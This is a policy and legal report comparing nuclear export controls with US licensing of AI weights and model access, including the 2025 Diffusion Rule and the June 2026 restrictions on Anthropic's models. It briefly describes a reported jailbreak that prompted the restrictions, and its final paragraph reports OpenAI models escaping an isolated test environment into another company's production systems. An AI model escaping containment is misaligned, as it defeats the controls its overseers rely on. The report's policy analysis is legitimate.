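American officials had worried about European centrifuges since the 1950s. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes how Washington ruled against Brazil's attempt to buy some from West Germany in 1954. Brazil still bought a number of machines, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American programme, feared that its own secrecy would be pointless if Dutch or German designs stayed open, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached an understanding to keep the technology secret, which was still in force when Khan entered the Almelo plant.

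A wider arrangement followed India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and have published common guidelines since 1978. The guidelines cover nuclear equipment, material, software and technology, and now also dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members promise to apply the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through their own licensing. They also tell one another about certain refusals so that a buyer turned away by one country cannot simply go to another.

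The Nuclear Suppliers Group only partly resolves American firms' complaint about Part 810, that foreign competitors would sell what they could not, because its members apply the same principles at different speeds. The Nuclear Energy Institute says in *Export Control Reform* that other leading suppliers take between five weeks and three months over authorisations that take several months in the United States. The group's principles also don't bind non-members. Pakistan has never belonged, so Khan broke no such commitment when he sold centrifuges to Libya. An American licence requirement for AI training know-how would have the same gap wherever a capable developer worked under a government that had not agreed to match it.

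### Whether knowledge or material is the constraint

The Pakistani case does not show what took up the ten years. Controls on teaching matter a good deal if the hard part was learning to make things work, but less if it was getting the uranium.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the strongest case that tacit knowledge, learned by doing, has been a large part of weapons design, in a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of the countries that had built the bomb.

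Some of the evidence comes from the first bomb project. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 expected the bomb to be fairly easy to build once they had the fissile material. They provided space for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

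Attempts to copy the American bomb are better evidence. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it and asked for 70 people, but needed many times that number. The work took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. The British had sent more than 20 scientists to Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a working manual from memory, but the British still needed five years to build a bomb. They never managed to cast the explosive parts in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

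These comparisons slightly overstate the support for the theory. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry during those four years, and Britain was short of money and staff, so we cannot tell how much of the time went on relearning skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that, as far as anyone knows, every country's first test worked. The only newcomer to fail was Livermore, a second American laboratory, which had full access to Los Alamos's data but had chosen to try something new. Pakistan's experience fits their argument better. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven bomb design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master the explosive system.

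If skill passes mainly from person to person, it seems to follow that suppliers should restrict training. Alisa Carrigan argued along these lines in *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, noting that countries had learned weapons skills in peaceful facilities abroad. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, replied that tacit knowledge need not stay tacit. Carrigan had mentioned that technicians need fabric gloves to assemble centrifuges. Shariati said that printing this detail had made it available to everyone, and that a country could discover it unaided anyway. He thought that anyone who took her argument seriously would have to censor books and journals as well. The gloves are an easy case because one sentence conveys the whole trick, which nobody has managed for casting explosives. But his point about discovery is harder to answer, because any country that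 keeps trying will learn.

R. Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, goes further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he describes a plant that would make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians and would fit in a school cafeteria, and it might cost as little as $20 million.

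According to a review by Jenkins, 13 of 20 countries built their centrifuges without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 14 countries that succeeded with minimal resources, and reports Kemp's view that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing why states want weapons, though he does not say that export controls are worthless.

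*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, however, concludes that the countries that caused the alarm (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea) could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, from exportcontrols.info, adds that enrichment has generally needed more foreign help than separating plutonium from used fuel.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kemp's claim is about a simple machine, whereas Khan had copied more advanced designs whose parts are harder to make. A government may also buy abroad because it is in a hurry, even if it could eventually manage alone. A declassified contractor's study in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, that a small secret plant would not be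 too difficult to build and that outside help would speed it up. On this reading, export controls delay a centrifuge program, and the delay shrinks as ordinary industry improves.

Matthew Fuhrmann's statistical study *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed. This held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. The link was strongest for countries that also faced security threats. According to the paper's summary, the data cover more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000.

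If Fuhrmann is right, a rule such as Part 810 addresses a real danger, even when it covers lessons on running an ordinary power station. But a government that fears its neighbour may already want a bomb and sign civil agreements to get closer to one. Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries fits this explanation as well as his own. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics on proliferation can settle such questions of causation at all. Nuclear weapons are also too rare to provide much data. MacKenzie and Spinardi list nine countries that had built them or were widely thought to have, and most countries that signed civil agreements are not among them.

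### What control of the material did

Controlling fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes in a bomb, has probably done more to keep the number of nuclear states small than controlling know-how has. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the hardest step in making a weapon. The basic design of a bomb has been public for decades. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents, but the students had no plutonium.

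Inspectors can also measure plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and look for a shortfall. This method has failed too. Iraq accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere until the 1991 war, and a plant as small as the one Kemp describes would be easy to miss. Still, an inspector who suspects a diversion knows what to look for, whereas there is no similar way to check what an engineer remembers after a week of questions.

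Licensing helped connect civil trade to these controls. GAO's sample included 72 authorisations for exports other than those to foreign employees. Of these, 70 expressly required peaceful use and American consent before the recipient passed the technology on. The other two relied on an existing agreement with China that contained similar promises. A supplier could also refuse to deal with a country that would not accept inspections. Licensing therefore gave suppliers leverage, provided the buyer wanted more fuel, parts or advice later.

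No one can say how much further nuclear weapons would have spread without licensing, because licensing developed alongside other controls and many countries never wanted the weapons. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, though no export rule required it to.

The closest AI counterpart to fissile material is the advanced chip, which a government can count. But chips have many harmless uses and, unlike plutonium, can be rented by the hour from a data centre in another country.

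## What happened when the United States licensed model weights and model access

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on both advanced chips and model weights in a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. In June 2026 the department instead used a letter to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two of its models without a licence. This requirement took effect within hours and lasted 18 days.

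### The 2025 control on weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled civilian goods and technology and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added ECCN 4E091 to the list, which covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) mathematical operations. The total included fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, but not collecting and preparing the data.

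BIS based its threshold on the amount of computation because it considered this a reasonable proxy for capability. It set the threshold at the level it expected of the next generation of models. Weights for models below that level were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so BIS thought licensing them would be ineffective.

ECCN 4E091 did not cover training know-how. BIS argued that outsiders could often find a model's basic design and supporting code in publications or work them out, but could do little with them without the weights or thousands of advanced chips. By that reasoning, controlling the weights and the chips would be enough. But BIS also attributed part of closed developers' lead over open-weight developers to unpublished algorithmic advances that got more capability out of the same computing power. Anyone who acquired those advances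 could train an equally capable model with fewer operations, perhaps few enough to stay below the threshold.

BIS exempted published weights. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since no one would have reason to divert their weights when better ones were free to download. To apply this exemption, a company had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open-weight models improved, and how many closed models the rule covered would depend on how far open-weight models trailed them.

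A fine-tuned version of a published model stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations estimated for the best published model, whichever was higher.

For weights that did fall under ECCN 4E091, the rules depended on where the recipient was and where its parent company had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 favoured foreign destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. If a company had its headquarters in one of them or in the United States and adopted specified security measures, it could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Other exports needed a licence, with a presumption of refusal unless the destination was on the favoured list. BIS justified this presumption on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, so it would be difficult to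 stop them from spreading if they reached the wrong hands even once.

The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet. BIS wanted foreigners to have the benefits of American models without having copies of the weights.

### Two invented models under the rule

Suppose the best published model is as capable as a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. An American developer has a closed model, Heron, that took 4 × 10^26. Heron's training compute is above both the fixed threshold and the estimate for the best published model, so ECCN 4E091 covers its weights. The restrictions on what the developer may do with the weights depend on the recipient.

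| Who would get Heron | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre in Singapore | No licence, if it meets the security conditions |
| A French bank's servers in Paris | No licence, if the bank meets the security conditions |
| An Indian bank's servers in Mumbai | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The developer's own data centre in Shanghai | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
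| A Chinese engineer on the developer's staff in California | No licence |
| A customer in Mumbai who sends prompts over the internet | No new restriction |

The engineer needs no licence because BIS exempted foreign employees of American companies, and of companies from the favoured destinations, from the new requirement. Part 810 gives reactor companies no exemption as broad. The exemption spared AI developers many applications, but the rule therefore added no check on the people best placed to copy the file. The security conditions applied only to copies that went abroad, so they did not cover a copy in the developer's data centre in Iowa.

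The other model, Wren, belongs to a medical software company that downloaded the best published model, trained it further on clinical notes and kept the result private. The published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The limit on Wren's further training is a quarter of that, 5 × 10^25, because this is higher than the fixed limit of 2 × 10^25. If the company used 3 × 10^25 operations, Wren is exempt. If it used 6 × 10^25, Wren is over the limit, and its total of 2.6 × 10^26 brings it under ECCN 4E091, even though more than three-quarters of that computation went into weights that anyone may download.

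If someone then published a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train, Heron and Wren would both become exempt, although neither had changed. A company could make these comparisons itself, using official guidance, or ask BIS to classify its model.

BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. Without this provision, a company could have avoided the licence requirement by training Heron in another country.

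### Repeal without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a partial repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

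In May 2026, GAO found, at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, that the press release counted as a rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the policy of non-enforcement therefore could not formally take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress. Another firm, Pillsbury, observed that companies had to weigh for themselves the risk of ignoring a control that was still in the regulations.

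A rule effective 19 November 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, along with the US claim to control weights trained abroad and the licence exception for favoured destinations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In the rule, BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

The control on weights therefore left no record of applications, refusals or waiting times comparable to GAO's figures for nuclear licences. BIS had expected the whole rule, which covered chips as well as weights, to generate about 800 more submissions, roughly nine times the number of authorisations in GAO's six-year sample. It is unknown whether the bureau could have assessed the security of foreign data centres at that rate.

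### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule. It had used these letters before, for instance to restrict Nvidia's sales of some products to China. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one addressed to Anthropic.

The letter concerned two new models. Mythos 5 had unusually strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was essentially the same model with safeguards for public use, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

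Days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Amazon then raised concerns with the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, and HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave it 90 minutes to comply. The company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

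Lutnick said the recipients he feared were military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

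Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no technical evaluation that would let outsiders judge its severity. The company did not deny that Fable 5 had weaknesses. It had said at launch that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, and it argued that requiring perfect resistance would stop every developer from releasing new models.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Mythos 5 to go to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" in talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

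Commerce lifted both requirements on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

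### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

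The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the provisions unprecedented. Section 744.22 is tied to specific countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Japanese. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

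The central dispute is about remote access. A lawyer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

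Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

The essay considers the objection that access might gradually release the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. It responds by comparing access to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison may understate the danger, given the large-scale distillation that US agencies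 have alleged. But that danger could hardly justify treating a single question from a Canadian lawyer as an export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the government might also be able to treat an individual answer from a model as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. A detailed answer about a controlled weapon component might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers or items.

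The government's position is stronger for employees who work with the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. On this point, a court could uphold the letter for some of Anthropic's foreign researchers and reject it for the company's customers.

Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this authority now. The bill suggests that BIS lacks the authority but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt.

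Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also raised a procedural objection. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether anyone had tested competing models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the requirement.

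Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked the court to cancel the directive and bar its enforcement, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It also cited the protection that American sanctions law gives to informational materials, which is related to free speech.

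No ruling in the Legion case had been reported by early December 2026. Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed the harm the company wanted the court to stop. A judge may therefore find nothing left to decide, and the government could use the same legal theory again without a court having tested it.

### Speed, precision and side effects

The letter shows that the US government can cut off a commercial AI model in an evening. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to a service with hundreds of millions of users. It disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

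Relief also came fairly quickly. The organisations listed in the annex waited two weeks for Mythos 5 and the public waited just under three for Fable 5, whereas applicants for nuclear authorisations had typically waited months. But a cabinet secretary was personally involved, and Anthropic was the only company in the queue. Licensing would probably take longer under a standing requirement that covered every frontier model and every foreign customer.

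Commerce ended the episode by exempting some recipients and then dropping the licence requirement, after talks that produced new safeguards and a promise to cooperate on future releases. It did not grant Anthropic a licence. In practice, the requirement gave the government leverage in the talks, as nuclear licensing had given suppliers leverage in theirs.

The letter's wording did not restrict American customers, but they lost access to the models along with everyone else because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Better identity checks would have solved that problem, but a nationality test would still be poorly suited to the danger that reportedly prompted the letter, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. Such a test fits the stated concern about foreign intelligence services somewhat better, though a competent service could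 use an American front company or a borrowed account.

The exemptions of 26 June illustrate that access is easier to control when the customers are known. Commerce released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had been offering Mythos 5 to organisations it could name, so officials could approve a list of them, but nobody could draw up such a list for Fable 5's customers.

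Foreign companies learned that they could lose an American model without notice. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allied countries that had been using the models. HSF Kramer noted that multinational teams might have to withhold a tool from colleagues in the same office. It also found that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy during the episode to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their business customers to consider checking AI users' nationality themselves.

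Other developers may also have changed their behaviour. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration approved the release in early July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

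The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic made the voluntary scheme effectively compulsory, because every developer now knew what might happen if it refused. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. OpenAI's statement confirms that the government asked and the company agreed, but not why it agreed. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay even without the action against Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the details of the scheme in August but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check what it requires.

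It is unclear whether the 18-day shutdown made anyone safer. No public evidence shows that a foreign intelligence service had been using either model, or that the shutdown interrupted any such use. The letter also did not make the weights harder to steal.

### The powers that remained in December 2026

Since 19 November 2026, no entry on Commerce's control list has covered the weights of AI models as such. Unlisted technology can generally leave the United States without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed destination or a blacklisted recipient, or is intended for a forbidden use. The list therefore does not require an American developer to get a licence before putting a copy of its best model on a server in Mumbai.

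Commerce can still stop a particular transfer by sending another is-informed letter. The provisions that Lutnick cited in June remain in force, and the legal objections to them are weaker for weights than for remote access, because sending the file abroad transfers the technology itself. But officials must learn of or foresee a transfer in time to send the letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know in advance which models the government was worried about.

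The November rule focuses on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in Malaysia or elsewhere that they could not import.

The restriction could also affect access to models. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained that it extends to data centres whose customers train AI models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A cloud provider in Singapore might therefore have to ask whether an American or European customer is using its chips to serve a model to a Chinese company. The restriction controls models indirectly, through hardware, and does not apply to weights that a developer sends abroad.

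The rule's legal basis is also disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act. The firm doubts that existing law allows everything in the rule. But the rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter in one respect, because it attaches the licence requirement to chips, which BIS undoubtedly controls. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

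The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access to items already subject to export rules, which would answer the main objection to the June letter. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The Center for American Progress also names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to govern the most advanced models. The center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a power could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, which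 ECCN 4E091 would have left it free to do.

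## Legal arguments over licensing training know-how

The 2025 rule on model weights did not cover training know-how, and the June 2026 letters concerned two finished models. An American developer can therefore usually teach a foreign company how to train a frontier model without government permission, whereas a reactor vendor needs general or specific authorisation under Part 810 to teach reactor technology. Congress or the Commerce Department could try to close this gap with a similar rule for AI. The drafters would have to define what the rule covers, and it would have to survive challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech.

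### How well the nuclear model fits

| Element | Civil nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thing controlled | Unpublished data and assistance for reactors and the fuel cycle | Unpublished training code, recipes, experimental results and advice |
| How the law defines it | By its link to plutonium or enriched uranium | No physical product to refer to; computing power is a rough proxy |
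| Who holds it | Reactor vendors, fuel companies, power companies and laboratories | A handful of developers and their research staff |
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material, which has a narrow range of uses | Advanced chips, which have many harmless uses |
| What is already public | The physics and the basic design of a bomb | Many training methods and capable open-weight models |
| How anyone notices a breach | Inspectors measure material; leaks of know-how surface through company reports and informants | Access logs and informants; no material to measure |
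| Who else must join | Other supplier countries, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group | China above all; no equivalent group exists |

Defining the controlled know-how would probably cause the most trouble. Drafters could borrow the threshold of 10^26 operations from the 2025 rule and cover unpublished technology for training any model above it. But researchers often try a new method on small models before they use it on large ones, so the threshold would not separate frontier know-how from the rest. Drafters could instead list the methods they want to protect, which would be clearer, but the government would have to publish the list, and a rival could use it to learn which methods work.

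The nuclear comparison works better for chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that a government could track. They found the chip supply chain narrower in places than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. But chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for border officials to detect.

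Sastry and colleagues thought the nuclear analogy failed for weights. A published bomb design doesn't supply plutonium, but published weights let people skip the training run, the step that needs the most chips. Training know-how is closer to the bomb design, because anyone who obtains it still needs the chips for a training run. Chip controls would therefore limit the damage from leaked know-how more than from leaked weights.

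Agreement among suppliers would involve fewer countries than in the nuclear case but might be harder to reach. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. China would therefore be both an essential member of a suppliers' group and the main target of American controls. When the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it and the United States already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them from others. In an AI agreement, China and the United States would each have to give up something they still want from the other.

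### The encryption cases

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher examine how American courts might treat limits on AI research. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train a model but not the model's weights. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour restricting dangerous AI, so their conclusion about algorithms is a concession.

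Their argument depends on whether people use the material to communicate with one another. Engineers write training algorithms in readable programming languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues, and learn many of them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a model's weights number by number. A model can have trillions of weights, which give instructions to a machine, and even specialists understand little about how they produce an answer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also describes weights as purely functional.

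The distinction comes from litigation over encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and its human-readable source code. He argued that the licence rule stopped him from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences. A federal district court in California agreed in 1996 that his code was speech. On appeal in 1999, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend protection to the object code that computers run. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code.

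Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, won a similar point in another federal appeals court in 2000. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, responded to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models by repeating its old principle that "code is speech". That principle goes further than the court rulings. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and Mark and Scher read it narrowly, as protecting Snuffle because its author used it to communicate with other researchers. *Junger* left open the possibility of regulating what a program does. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

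Later courts have often upheld restrictions on software even when they accepted that it might be speech. In the most relevant case, from 2008, an engineer in Arizona faced charges of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. He argued that code is speech, but the court let the indictment stand. Constitutional protection for training code would therefore make a licence rule harder to defend, but would not necessarily defeat it.

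Comparing weights to object code could also weaken the government's case. Export regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so a developer might argue that it can show weights to its foreign staff without a licence. The government would reply that weights are "technology" rather than software, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers probable.

### Secrecy orders and licences for private transfers

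Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish, but a frontier developer usually wants to keep its methods secret. A rule modelled on Part 810 would apply only when the developer shares unpublished know-how with a foreign recipient. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Commerce Department's export regulations avoid most free-speech problems by exempting published information. Commerce can usually control unpublished proprietary software much as it controls physical goods, without a serious First Amendment challenge.

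Training know-how also passes through lessons and conversations, which look more like speech than a software file does. The government's most helpful precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, from 2010. An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court accepted that the ban on such help restricted speech but upheld it. Mark and Scher cite the case in support of restricting the release of dangerous models, but it seems at least as relevant to teaching. However, the ban applied only to help for listed organisations, and a rule that covered every foreign engineer would be harder to justify on the same grounds.

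Mark and Scher also consider having the government classify AI research. A researcher who published a finding that officials had declared secret could face the same penalties as someone who discloses other classified information. The rule would apply even to Americans talking to other Americans. To block publication in advance, the government would have to seek a court order called a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government lost in 1971 when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

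Commercial research might get weaker protection than academic research, but Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover both. They think classification is much harder to defend than a system in which developers apply for approval before releasing a model.

An approval system that restricts protected speech must set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let applicants go to court, and place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. Part 810 would fall well short of these requirements. Its ten factors for judging applications end with a catch-all, it sets no deadline for a decision, and the Secretary must make a favourable finding before a transfer can go ahead. Part 810 avoids much of the problem by exempting published information. If Congress copied its procedure without that exemption, courts would have good reason to strike down the law.

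### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

The United States has one law that makes research secret without an official classifying it. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Under the "born secret" doctrine, this information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to do so, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

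Only one case has directly tested the doctrine against the First Amendment. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government replied that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that a hydrogen bomb could end both the right to live and the right to speak. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

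*The Progressive* is the best precedent for classifying AI research, but it is weak. It does not bind other courts, and the order did not keep the information secret. The judge also knew how destructive hydrogen bombs are, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government could now offer somewhat more evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. But that incident involved particular models running with reduced safeguards. It would be much harder to show that publishing a training method causes immediate harm, because someone would first have to spend months and a great deal of money training a model with it.

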